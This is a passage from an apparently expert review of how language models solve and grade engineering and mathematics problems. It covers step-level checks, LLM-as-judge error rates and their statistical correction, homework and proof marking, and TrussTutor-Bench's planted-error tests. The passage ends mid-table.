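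Qwen3-235B has the highest rate, 23.2%, but it also writes out far more arithmetic, which raises a model's rate in this column because each calculation is another chance to slip. If a share $F$ of responses contains at least one slip and each response has $c$ calculations, all equally prone to error, the rate per calculation is $1-(1-F)^{1/c}$. That is about 2.6% for Qwen3-235B and 4.1% for gpt-oss-20b, so Qwen3-235B is probably the more accurate of the two at arithmetic.

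The flags are mostly genuine, since an expert confirmed 171 of the 189 they could judge. It is less clear that the flags reveal unsound reasoning, because most of these models first work through the problem in a chain of thought, and the checks cover only the response that follows. A model may have found the right value in its chain of thought and made the mistake while writing the response.

Coverage is most informative when the answer is wrong. Wrong answers from the last four models in the table still contain 46% to 59% of the expected intermediate results. To check for accidental matches, Gull and colleagues compared the same responses with the intermediate results of a different version of the problem, and at most 17.5% matched. Up to a quarter of these models' wrong answers contain every intermediate result, so a score of zero can mean that a derivation failed early or only on the last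 line.

### What the step checks miss

Coverage favors responses that follow the reference solution's route. One problem gives the velocity of a fluid as $u=-xy$ and $v=x^2-2y^2$ and asks for the vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at $x=1.3$. The reference solution calculates two slopes at that point, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts them to get 3.9. One model subtracted the formulas for the slopes first, got $3x$, and then inserted 1.3. Its solution was neater but scored 33% because it skipped two of the three intermediate results. Excluding results that a response's own route didn't need raises Claude Sonnet 5's coverage to 98.4% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's to 98.2%, which nearly eliminates the gap between them.

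A solution can misstate a rule and still pass every numerical check. Gull and colleagues took a correct solution about water in a channel and changed the formula for the hydraulic radius from $A/P$ to $P/A$, but left the calculation, $6.48/7.5=0.864$, unchanged. The arithmetic, the intermediate result and the final answer were all still correct. They planted 60 such errors, and the numerical checks found none. Each of the four language models that read the altered steps recognised at most about a third of the errors.

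For a separate study, experts labelled every step in 300 responses from five other models and found 178 wrong steps behind correct answers, of which 175 were calculation slips. A model that answers an EngTrace question correctly has therefore rarely used a wrong principle, probably because a wrong principle usually changes the number, a safeguard that proofs and multiple-choice questions lack.

The checks also miss most of the flawed steps behind correct answers. Together, the arithmetic check and a language model that reviews the remaining steps found 36% of them, and about 30% of the flags they raised in those solutions were false alarms. A low flag rate therefore doesn't mean that a model's derivations are free of errors.

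### Where Gemini 3 Flash fails on CFE-Bench

EngTrace locates errors in a finished response. Gao and colleagues intervened in the solution to find out what help a model needs to get the answer right. They used the CFE-Bench items that Gemini 3 Flash had failed, including 126 text-only items. A language model divided the instructor's solution to each item into short questions with checkable answers, and people corrected the result.

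The problem about the charged plates has eleven such steps, which differ in difficulty. The first is to write the current as a sum of two parts, the second is to find the field at the plate, and the sixth is to find how the charge density changes with time. The tenth is to combine two terms, which gives zero, and the eleventh is to state that the current is zero.

In the first experiment, Gemini 3 Flash received the problem, all earlier steps with their correct answers, and the next question. It answered correctly about 80% to 90% of the time, although it had failed every one of these problems as a whole. Gao and colleagues conclude that a lack of knowledge about single steps is not the main cause of failure. But at that rate, the model still gets one or two steps wrong in an average solution, and a single step it can't do is enough to explain a failure. Each question also tells the model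 what to calculate next, which it would otherwise have to work out itself.

In the second experiment, the model attempted the whole problem with help, eight times for each kind of help and each step. The table lists the kinds of help from most to least effective.

| What the model receives besides the problem | How well it then solves the problem |
|---|---|
| All steps up to a certain point, with answers | Best |
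| The same steps, questions only | Clearly worse |
| One step, with its answer | Nearly as well as with the list of questions |
| One step, question only | Poorly throughout |

A single correct intermediate result thus helps a solver almost as much as a long list of the right questions. The block and puck example shows why this is plausible. A solver given the hint "Which quantity is the same at every collision?" learns that such a quantity exists but still has to find it. If the hint is instead that closing speed times distance from the wall always equals $v_0L$, the solver needs only the conservation of energy to reach the answer in two lines.

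Gao and colleagues interpret the findings as evidence that models struggle to derive correct intermediate results and carry them forward. This explanation fits the findings, but a supplied result helps in several ways. It removes the steps that lead to it, and it lets the model notice that its own derivation went wrong. It also shows how the instructor read an ambiguous problem. If the answer key is wrong, a result from the same faulty solution may lead the model to the same wrong answer as the key. Because Gemini 3 Flash could use only 16,000 tokens for thinking, skipping steps may also have let it finish within that limit.

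Near the end of a solution, the help can effectively give away the answer, as the tenth step of the plates problem does. But including the answers helped most in the middle, so this can't be the whole explanation. Luck on a second attempt can't fully explain it either, since the model still did poorly when it received only one question.

### Do errors accumulate?

A common explanation for such failures is that small errors add up. If a solution has $n$ steps and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole solution succeeds with probability $p^n$. For eleven steps at 90%, this is

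$$0.9^{11}=0.31,$$

and at 80% it is only 9%. A model that is good at every step would then fail most problems.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. If a model always gets ten of the eleven steps right and always gets the other one wrong, it averages 91% per step but never solves the problem. If it instead gets every step right in 90% of its attempts and every step wrong in the rest, it averages 90% per step and solves the problem 90% of the time. An average of 90% per step is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0% to 90%.

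Gao and colleagues also measured the 80% to 90% only on items that Gemini 3 Flash had failed. These items probably contain harder steps than the items it solved, so multiplying the rates can't predict its score on the whole benchmark.

The lengths of the solutions allow a better test. Gemini 3 Flash solved 58.7% of the text-only items, whose reference solutions average 10.7 steps, with a standard deviation of about 4. If every step in every problem were equally hard, its success rate per step would have to be about 95%. It would then fail long problems more often than short ones, and the problems it failed would average about two steps longer than those it solved. The actual difference is only 0.3 steps (10.9 against 10.6), with a margin of error of about one step. For items with images the difference is about 1.4 steps, but there are too few of them to draw a conclusion. On the text-only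 items, at least, the number of steps explains little of the model's failures, and which steps a problem requires must matter more.

EngTrace found a different pattern for weak models. The table shows how often two models scored zero, by number of intermediate results in the reference solution. The middle column shows the failure rate expected if each intermediate result carried an independent 6.1% risk of failure, which is gpt-oss-20b's failure rate on problems with one intermediate result.

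| Intermediate results | gpt-oss-20b | Predicted by accumulation | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 19.0% | 17.2% | 0.3% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.6% | 22% to 27% | 1.3% |
| 6 or more | 25.4% | at least 31% | 1.1% |

The prediction works fairly well for gpt-oss-20b, except on the longest problems. Claude Sonnet 5's results show no visible trend after the second row. Across all eleven models, each further intermediate result multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.09 to 1.33. A model that gets 5% of problems wrong would get about 12% wrong if each problem had five more intermediate results. But longer problems may also involve harder engineering. When Gull and colleagues tested the models individually, the effect held for only three of them.

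The strongest evidence that errors accumulate across steps comes from tasks where length is the only difficulty. *LEAD* (2026) describes puzzles and algorithms in which models must carry out many simple operations in a row, and accuracy falls quickly as the sequence grows. Coursework is rarely like this. A long hand calculation comes close, but a derivation usually has one or two steps that require insight.

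Research on other kinds of problems also suggests that errors cluster. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), people marked the steps of three models' solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The solutions had about nine steps each, and 58% of all steps were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest share of correct steps and wrote the longest solutions. If its errors had been independent, fewer than one of its 72 solutions would be expected to be flawless, but four were. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that a model's earlier mistakes make further ones more likely, which is one possible reason for the clustering.

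Models can also recover from wrong steps. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced how steps in a chain of thought depend on earlier ones. Of the wrong steps, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, mostly because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was correct anyway, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. These are percentages of wrong steps rather than of problems, and one wrong step can be enough to make an answer wrong. Still, they weaken Gao and colleagues' argument that longer solutions give errors more chances to accumulate, since a model may use some of the extra steps to check its work.

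### Marking stage by stage

In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026) tried to mark whether a model states sensible assumptions and reads a diagram correctly, which neither EngTrace nor the CFE-Bench experiments assess. They collected 696 engineering problems with diagrams and tested vision-language models (VLMs), which accept both images and text. Each solution had to follow eight stages: describing the problem, stating assumptions, reading the diagram, choosing equations, planning the solution, doing the algebra, interpreting the result and giving the answer.

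A language model marked every stage separately. A stage starts with 10 points and loses 2, 4, 7 or 10 for each error, depending on its severity. The score then drops further if the stages it builds on were poor. If $Y_t$ is the mark for stage $t$ and $S_p$ the adjusted score of each of the $N_t$ stages before it, the adjusted score is

$$S_t=Y_t\times\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_p\frac{S_p}{10}.$$

The algebra, for example, depends on the equations and the plan. If their adjusted scores are 6 and 8, flawless algebra gets 7 points. The final score is the average of the stage scores, minus deductions for missing stages, unanswered parts, wordiness and physically impossible results.

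Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.87 out of 10 under this scheme, but 8.00 when the same grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked the same solutions in a single pass. Marking the stages separately gave an average of 7.19. The adjustment for earlier stages lowered it to 5.03, and the deductions at the end took off the remaining 2.2 points. These figures suggest that most of the gap comes from the adjustment and the deductions rather than from errors the single pass overlooked, although Wasiq and colleagues attribute it to the leniency of single-pass marking.

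The adjustment also carries lost points forward into later stages. In a chain of four stages that each deserve 9 points, the fourth gets only $10\times0.9^4=6.6$. The marks before the adjustment are therefore a better guide to where a model fails. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, these range from 7.3 to 8.7 for the problem description, assumptions, diagrams and equations, but fall to 4.3 for algebra. The final answers average 5.7. EngTrace also found calculation to be the weakest point, though the marks here come from a grader that may spot arithmetic errors more easily than misread diagrams.

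Scores here depend heavily on the grader. When Qwen3-VL-32B replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 2.87 to 0.95. In the single pass, however, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the higher score, 8.86 against 8.00, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct for the difference between the graders.

Wasiq and colleagues report a correlation of 0.975 between the automated scores and those of nine engineering students, but the students did not mark the solutions independently. They saw each automated score and chose whether it was about right, slightly off, or much too high or low, and the researchers then adjusted the score by at most 2 points. If the automated scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 and the students had always disagreed by the full 2 points, in random directions, the correlation would still have been about 0.87. The students considered 48.9% of the automated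 scores about right, which is a more useful figure than the correlation.

A language model adds much less error when its task is narrower. In EngTrace, MiMo-V2.5-Pro decides only whether a response reached a specific value, and only for the 11% to 24% of intermediate results that the program can't find. When Gull and colleagues had Grok 4.6 repeat these decisions on 201 responses, no model's coverage changed by more than 2 percentage points.

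## Judging a solution with the correct answer in hand

Wasiq and colleagues found that a solution's mark can depend heavily on which language model grades it. To find out which of two graders deserves more trust, researchers have to test the grading itself. In the easier version of this test, the grader receives the problem, someone else's solution, and either the correct answer or a full reference solution. It doesn't have to solve the problem because it can compare the solution with what it was given, like a teaching assistant with a marking scheme.

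### μ-MATH and its measures

Chernyshev and colleagues built a test of this kind, μ-MATH, from their U-MATH problems. *U-MATH & μ-MATH*, an overview by Toloka, the company behind both benchmarks, reports that the team picked 271 problems by hand and had four models solve each one, producing 1,084 solutions. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 (8B according to the original paper, 70B according to Toloka). Mathematicians and Gradarius's answer-verification software determined which solutions were correct. For each solution, the checker is given the problem and the reference answer and has to accept or reject the solution.

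μ-MATH is harder than ordinary grading because the team chose problems whose solutions are difficult to judge. The integral of $\sin 2x$ illustrates the difficulty in a simple form. If the reference answer is $-\tfrac12\cos 2x+C$ and a solution ends with $\sin^2 x+C$, the solution is correct, because the two functions differ only by the constant $\tfrac12$, which $C$ absorbs. A checker that doesn't know or derive this identity will probably reject it.

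Toloka's *U-MATH / μ-MATH leaderboard* gives each checker's results as percentages. For GPT-4o, they correspond to these counts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 407 | 174 | 581 |
| Wrong solutions | 71 | 432 | 503 |

GPT-4o accepted 407 of the 581 correct solutions, a true positive rate (TPR) of 70.1%, and rejected 432 of the 503 wrong ones, a true negative rate (TNR) of 85.9%.

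To rank checkers by a single number, μ-MATH uses the macro-averaged F1 score. For each of the two verdicts, "accept" and "reject", one calculates

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{times the verdict was right}}{\text{times the checker gave it}+\text{times it should have given it}}.$$

GPT-4o accepted 478 solutions, 407 of them correctly, and should have accepted 581, so its F1 for accepting is $2\times407/(478+581)=76.9\%$. It rejected 606, 432 of them correctly, and should have rejected 503, so its F1 for rejecting is $2\times432/(606+503)=77.9\%$. The macro average is the unweighted mean of the two, 77.4%.

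Macro-averaged F1 penalises a checker that always gives the same verdict. If 90 of 100 solutions are correct and a checker accepts all 100, its verdicts are right 90% of the time. But its F1 is 95% for accepting and zero for rejecting, so the macro average is 47%.

### Solving well and judging well

OpenAI's o1 had the highest macro F1, 89.5%. These results date from early 2025, and in August 2026 the leaderboard still listed no newer model. The table compares some of the models' scores as checkers with their scores as solvers on the whole of U-MATH.

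| Checker | U-MATH problems solved | Macro F1 | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.8% | 89.5% | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| o1-mini | 76.3% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 86.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 73.1% | 83.2% | 91.3% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.7% | 82.2% | 76.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o | 50.2% | 77.4% | 70.1% | 85.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.7% | 74.8% | 62.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 59.5% | 74.0% | 80.9% | 66.8% |
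| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.5% | 61.9% | 76.6% | 47.9% |

The first four are reasoning models. Their rates all match whole-number counts out of 138 correct and 138 wrong solutions, so Toloka seems to have tested them on only about a quarter of the set. With so few solutions, the 95% Wilson interval is 85% to 94% for o1's TPR and 82% to 93% for its TNR.

Models that are better at solving problems are usually better at checking solutions, but there are clear exceptions. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved more problems than GPT-4o but accepted a third of the wrong solutions, while GPT-4o accepted a seventh. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a weak solver on U-MATH but checked solutions as well as Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 57.8% of the problems.

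Checkers with similar F1 scores can also err in opposite directions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is strict and rejects more than a third of the correct solutions, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B is lenient.

How well a checker performs also depends on which model wrote the solution. Of the 18 checkers, 13 had their highest F1 on solutions by Llama, the weakest of the four models that wrote solutions, probably because a weak model's errors are more obvious. GPT-4o, for example, rejected 91% of Llama's wrong solutions but only 83% to 84% of the other models'. Checkers showed little sign of favouring their own solutions. GPT-4o accepted 17% of its own wrong solutions, about the same share as for Gemini 1.5 Pro's and Qwen's.

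### How a checker's errors change a score

Many benchmarks use a language model as the grader, so these error rates carry over into published scores. As with full-text grading on CFE-Bench, which favoured weak models, a solver with a true accuracy of $p$ can expect a score of

$$s=p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)(1-\text{TNR}).$$

With a TPR of 89% and a TNR of 90%, roughly the level of o1, a solver with a true accuracy of 90% gets

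$$0.9\times0.89+0.1\times0.10=0.811,$$

or about 81%. Sorting the terms differently shows what happens at other levels:

$$s=(1-\text{TNR})+p\,(\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1)=0.10+0.79\,p.$$

A solver that is always right scores 89%, and one that is always wrong scores 10%. The two kinds of grading error cancel out when true accuracy is about 48%, and the measured gap between any two solvers is about a fifth smaller than the true gap.

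The macro F1 score doesn't measure the size of the distortion. QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 differ by only one point in macro F1, but the solver with 90% accuracy would score 85% with QwQ's rates and 70% with DeepSeek-R1's.

Anyone who knows both rates can reverse the calculation:

$$p=\frac{s+\text{TNR}-1}{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1}.$$

In the example, the formula gives $(0.811+0.90-1)/0.79=0.90$, as it should. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on imperfect tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language models that grade.

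In practice the rates are unknown, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a calibration set, a sample of solutions that people have marked. The sample's size limits the precision of the result. Suppose people mark 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions, and the grader has the rates above and accepts 811 of 1,000 new ones. The corrected accuracy is 90%, plus or minus about 8 points. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the TPR, because most of the new solutions are correct, so marking more correct solutions would help far more than marking more wrong ones. The paper proposes a method for dividing the effort between the two.

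### When the correction is unsafe

The formula divides by $\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1$, which is zero for a checker that guesses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists better-than-chance judging among the method's assumptions, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the divisor is small. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest checker on μ-MATH, is close to guessing, with a TPR of 48.7% and a TNR of 55.9%. Its divisor is 0.046, so the formula multiplies any error in the observed score by more than 20. If this model accepted 50% of a solver's answers, the formula would give the solver a true accuracy of 128%.

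A checker's rates measured on one set of solutions may also be wrong for another. On U-MATH's text-only problems, o1 scored 93.1% when graded by an ensemble of reasoning models. Correcting this score with o1's own rates as a checker on μ-MATH gives 103%, which is impossible. The ensemble may be a better checker than o1, but it also had easier solutions to grade, because μ-MATH contains the problems that are hardest to judge. Rates measured on μ-MATH are therefore too pessimistic for ordinary grading.

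The same concern applies when researchers measure a model's error rates on a small sample and apply them to a larger set. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. The researchers measured its error rates on 164 pairs and used them to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. Their confidence intervals include the uncertainty in those rates, but the correction still assumes that GPT-5.4 errs equally often throughout the larger set.

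Comparing solvers also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for each one. On μ-MATH, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 70.9% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's correct solutions but only 57.9% of GPT-4o's. If both solvers were right 60% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro would score about 48% and GPT-4o about 39%. Correcting both scores with the same average error rates wouldn't remove this gap, so a careful comparison needs a calibration sample for each solver.

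*Catching One in Five* (2026), which tests automated judges of customer-service-style transactions, also considers a judge that reports no failures. A judge that misses most failures may report none whether there are few or many, so a count of zero puts no useful limit on the true number. The paper also cautions against applying a rate measured at one level of detail to another. A rate measured on whole solutions, for instance, doesn't apply to verdicts on single steps.

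### Marking circuit homework

Students need a marker to tell them more than whether their solution is right or wrong. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Homework Assessment in Circuit Analysis*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 283 handwritten solutions by 37 students to 119 textbook problems at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They converted the solutions to typed text and gave three models each solution along with the official solution and a short statement of the final answer, but not the problem text or the circuit diagram.

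Each model had to comment on five criteria. A former teaching assistant on the course judged the comments and counted partly correct ones as failures. The table shows the share of correct comments.

| Criterion | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 48% | 89% | 93% |
| Method | 75% | 96% | 98% |
| Final answer | 47% | 84% | 84% |
| Arithmetic | 35% | 83% | 78% |
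| Units | 53% | 90% | 72% |

Unlike TPRs and TNRs, these percentages depend on how often the students made each kind of mistake. Most students used a suitable method, so a marker that always approved the method would do well on that criterion. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B tends to approve, which helps it on completeness and method. Students left out units more often, so Llama's leniency put it 18 points behind GPT-4o on that criterion.

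GPT-4o misjudged at least part of one final answer in six, even with the correct answer in front of it. In many of the examples, it failed to recognise equivalent forms. It told students that $-16/6$ ohms was wrong because the answer was $-8/3$, and that $\sqrt{74}$ was wrong because it should be 8.602. It also rejected $-3\sin(2t+30^\circ)$ where the official solution had $3\cos(2t+120^\circ)$, which is the same function. In another case, a student had swapped the names of two currents, and GPT-4o reported arithmetic errors in both.

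Errors of this kind are fairly easy to anticipate, and Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent them in *Enhancing Large Language Models for Automated Homework Assessment in Undergraduate Circuit Analysis*. They gave GPT-4o separate prompts for method, completeness and units, and a single prompt for the final answer and arithmetic. They also added a short description of the circuit, the intended method, and hints about its typical mistakes. Of 87 solutions from the two most elementary topics, the number assessed correctly on every criterion rose from 65 (74.7%) to 85 (97.7%).

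The improvement is large but may not carry over to other homework. The hints include some of the cases that GPT-4o had got wrong, such as $\sqrt{74}$ and 8.602, and the 87 solutions probably come from the same collection as those cases. One hint is to assume the method was valid whenever the final answer is correct. This prevents unfair criticism of unusual methods, but also keeps the model from detecting a wrong method that happened to give the right answer.

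The team also reran 13 assessments that GPT-4o had got wrong and counted 11 as fixed. In one of the 11, the student is still asked to double-check $-16/6$ because "it should simplify to a different fraction". A student could easily take this to mean that the answer is wrong.

### Finding the first mistake

A useful marker also has to say where a solution goes wrong. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested whether models can do this on school-level problems. Every solution contained an error, so the models only had to name the first faulty step.

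One of the two datasets, from *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (Daheim, Macina and colleagues, 2024), contains 1,002 wrong "student" solutions written by GPT-3.5. Teachers marked the first wrong step in each, and a second annotator repeated a tenth of the work. Agreement was substantial but imperfect (0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), so even an excellent checker would not match every label.

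Srivatsa and colleagues gave the models three levels of help. The table shows how often the models named the right step, compared with 18.3% for a random choice.

| Model | Problem and student's solution | Plus reference solution | Plus corrected version of the student's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% |
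| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% |

Even when given the full reference solution, the best model missed the first error more than a third of the time. On the second dataset, which has harder problems and about 13 steps per solution instead of 6, GPT-4o found the first error in 39.3% of cases without the reference and 43.7% with it.

The reference solution is of limited help because it often takes a different route from the student's. In one example, the student introduces an unknown $x$ and needs six steps, while the reference solution reaches the answer directly in three. The two share no intermediate result until the student's fourth step, so a checker that compares them line by line finds differences throughout, most of which are not errors. The student's actual mistake is never working out the total number of kitchens in a space station,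 after correctly finding the number in each part.

Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first correct the student's solution using the reference, while keeping the student's approach. The corrected version matches the original almost step for step, so the mistake should be where the two differ. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B by 12 points but hardly changed that of the two best models. On the harder dataset, GPT-4o gained almost 6 points.

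The rewriting hurt Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which often left the student's mistake in place and added false steps later to reach the reference answer. In one such case, the model could solve the mistaken step when it worked on the problem alone. The other models' results also show only a weak link between solving a problem and finding the error in a student's solution.

To find out what makes an error hard to locate, Srivatsa and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which errors a model would find. Its most important input was the similarity between the reference and the student's work up to the mistake. This is modest evidence, because they judged the classifier by how well it fitted the data, and a near-perfect fit may mean it memorised individual cases. The gains from rewriting support the explanation more directly.

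All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models did much better on TrussTutor-Bench, even without a reference solution. But each flawed solution in that benchmark has just one planted error, which may be easier to find than the mistakes here.

### University proofs and the marking rubric

A proof has no final answer to compare, so the checker needs a rubric that describes what earns or loses marks. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models attempt 272 proof problems from upper-undergraduate and early graduate mathematics. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Where possible, two experts marked each problem, and a third settled disagreements. Seven models then marked the same proofs.

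The table compares three of them with the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues report the pass rates, the acceptance rates for failing proofs and DeepSeek-V3's rejection rate. The other figures come from applying the score formula to these.

| Marker | Pass rate | Failing proofs accepted | Passing proofs rejected | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | about 21% |
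| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | about 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | about 26% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is closest to the experts', but only because the bad proofs it passes are partly offset by the good proofs it fails. GPT-5.2 Pro makes fewer mistakes overall, but it still passes more than a third of the proofs that the experts failed, so its passes are weak evidence that a proof is sound.

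The models' bias also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average mark was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, Grok 4's average mark was 0.15 below the experts' and DeepSeek-V3's was 0.14 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that models reward combinatorial arguments that merely look rigorous and penalise routine steps in complex analysis that experts accept.

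Part of the pattern would appear even if the markers were equally strict in every subject. With its overall error rates, DeepSeek-V3 would underestimate the pass rate by about 10 percentage points in a subject where 95% of the proofs deserve to pass, and overestimate it by about 19 points where 40% do. The solvers did very well in complex analysis and badly in combinatorics, so much of the apparent difference in strictness may come from differences in the quality of the proofs.

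The judges' preference for their own model family was negligible. Two lenient judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, gave somewhat higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were below 0.17, so typesetting accounted for less than 3% of the variation in marks.

*LemmaBench* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that mathematicians found a model's verdicts on proofs of research-level results reliable. However, only about a dozen mathematicians took part, and the paper describes its results as preliminary.

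Gonzalez and colleagues also tested how much the rubric matters. The expert rubric allows steps that a specialist would consider obvious, while the course-specific rubric deducts marks for using an advanced theorem without deriving it, as an instructor might if the class hasn't covered it yet. Switching to the stricter rubric lowered the average mark that the grading models gave Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs from 0.957 to 0.926, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.883 to 0.866. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's marks and the human marks fell only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67.

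Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore such instructions and apply their own standard for a good proof. The experiment can't quite establish this, because the experts marked only with the expert rubric. Even a model that followed the course rubric perfectly would have changed few marks if few proofs relied on forbidden theorems. If many did, following that rubric should have lowered the model's agreement with the experts. Having people mark the proofs with the course rubric as well would show how much the marks should have changed.

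## Checking a solution without being given the answer

A student who asks a chatbot whether their homework is right usually has no answer key to share, so the chatbot must work out what is correct itself. This is harder than the task in μ-MATH, which supplies the correct answer, and closer to everyday use. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) found that the reasoning models of the time could hardly tell valid solutions to olympiad problems from clearly flawed ones. Models have improved a lot, but their scores still range from near-perfect to mediocre, partly because researchers set up such tests in very different ways.

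### A planted error in the block-and-puck problem

Suppose that a student solves the block-and-puck problem as follows. The first collision sends the puck off at a speed of $2v_0$, at a distance $L$ from the wall. As the gap narrows, the puck speeds up in proportion, so its speed times its distance from the wall stays at $2v_0L$. At the turning point the puck has all the energy and moves at $v_0\sqrt{M/m}$. Dividing one by the other gives

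$$x_{\min}=2L\sqrt{\frac{m}{M}}.$$

For a 100 kg block, a 1 kg puck and a distance of 2 m, that is 40 cm instead of 20 cm.

A checker with the answer key only has to notice the extra factor of 2. The usual quick tests don't reveal the error without the key, because the solution's answer is correctly a length, doesn't depend on $v_0$, and shrinks as the block gets heavier. The energy argument is also correct. The mistake is the claim about the puck's speed, because the quantity that stays constant is the closing speed times the distance.

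The second collision exposes the mistake. The block, still moving at about $v_0$, meets the puck at $L/3$ with a closing speed of $3v_0$. The two separate at the same speed, so the puck leaves at $4v_0$, and

$$4v_0\times\frac{L}{3}=\frac43\,v_0L,$$

not $2v_0L$.

The claim that the puck's speed times its distance stays constant is plausible because it is almost true for later collisions. As long as the block has hardly slowed down, the puck leaves the $n$th collision at a speed of $2nv_0$ and a distance of $L/(2n-1)$. In units of $v_0L$, the product is therefore 2, 1.33, 1.20, 1.14 and so on, and it settles near 1 once the puck is much faster than the block. A checker that knows the rule from problems with slowly moving walls, where it is a good approximation, may well accept the claim.

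The checker could instead solve the problem from scratch and compare answers. But this works only if it can solve the problem and doesn't make the same mistake as the solution it is checking. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes checkers that repeated a proof's flawed reasoning and then approved it.

A correct verdict doesn't prove that the checker found the mistake, either. The problem, as Gao and colleagues give it, requires the solver to analyse each collision, and the student analysed only the first. A checker that rejects the solution only because it is incomplete gives the right verdict but misses the mistake.

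### How the set-up affects the result

Asking for the first wrong step as well as a verdict makes lucky verdicts less likely, provided that the error isn't always in the same place. The share of correct solutions matters too. Suppose that a checker accepts 80% of correct solutions and rejects 75% of wrong ones. If half the solutions are correct, the share of its rejections that are justified is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.75}{0.5\times0.75+0.5\times0.20}=79\%.$$

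In a class where 90% of the solutions are correct, the same calculation gives 29%, so about seven in ten rejected solutions would be correct.

The wording of the question can make a checker more likely to accept or reject a solution. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* reports that a strict grading prompt brought the share of missed errors close to zero for most models, but notes that the models may simply have rejected most proofs. To measure the effect of a leading question, researchers need to ask both a neutral and a leading question about the same solutions. If a model rejects 10% of correct solutions after the neutral question and 30% after the leading one, the leading wording raised the rate by 20 percentage points.

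Benchmark designers also choose whether the errors in the solutions are planted or real, and whether a model checks its own solutions or another model's. Both choices make a large difference.

### TrussTutor-Bench

TrussTutor-Bench, which Apostolakis and colleagues published in October 2026, uses planted errors. Its 200 truss problems involve finding, for example, the forces in particular bars, the bars that carry no force, or the largest load a truss can bear. Two programs verify the answers. One works through the equilibrium equations step by step, as a student would, and the other treats the bars as springs and calculates all the forces together. The stiffness of the springs doesn't affect the result, because equilibrium alone determines the forces in these trusses. A problem enters the benchmark only if the two programs agree on every bar and a person has checked the problem and the result.

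The step-by-step solution also serves as the student's work. In one problem, three equal bars form a triangle that rests on supports at its two lower corners and carries 50 kN at the top. Each support takes 25 kN, so each sloping bar is under a compression of

$$\frac{25}{\sin 60^\circ}=28.87\text{ kN}.$$

The program plants one kind of error by reversing the signs in the equation for the turning effect of the loads. This gives support forces of 75 kN and −25 kN, which lead to a force of 86.60 kN in the sloping bars in the later steps. The other kind of error swaps the labels "tension" and "compression" without changing the sizes of the forces.

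When the student asked only whether the work was correct, each of the thirteen models caught at least 90.4% of the planted errors. An error counted as caught if the model rejected the work and named the faulty step. The models declared flawed work correct in only 30 of 2,795 checks, and in most of the other failures they named the wrong step.

In another test, the work had no errors, but the student insisted it was wrong, citing friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key. The table shows the results for 11 of the 13 models.

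| Model | Problems solved | Correct work accepted under pressure |
|---|---|---|
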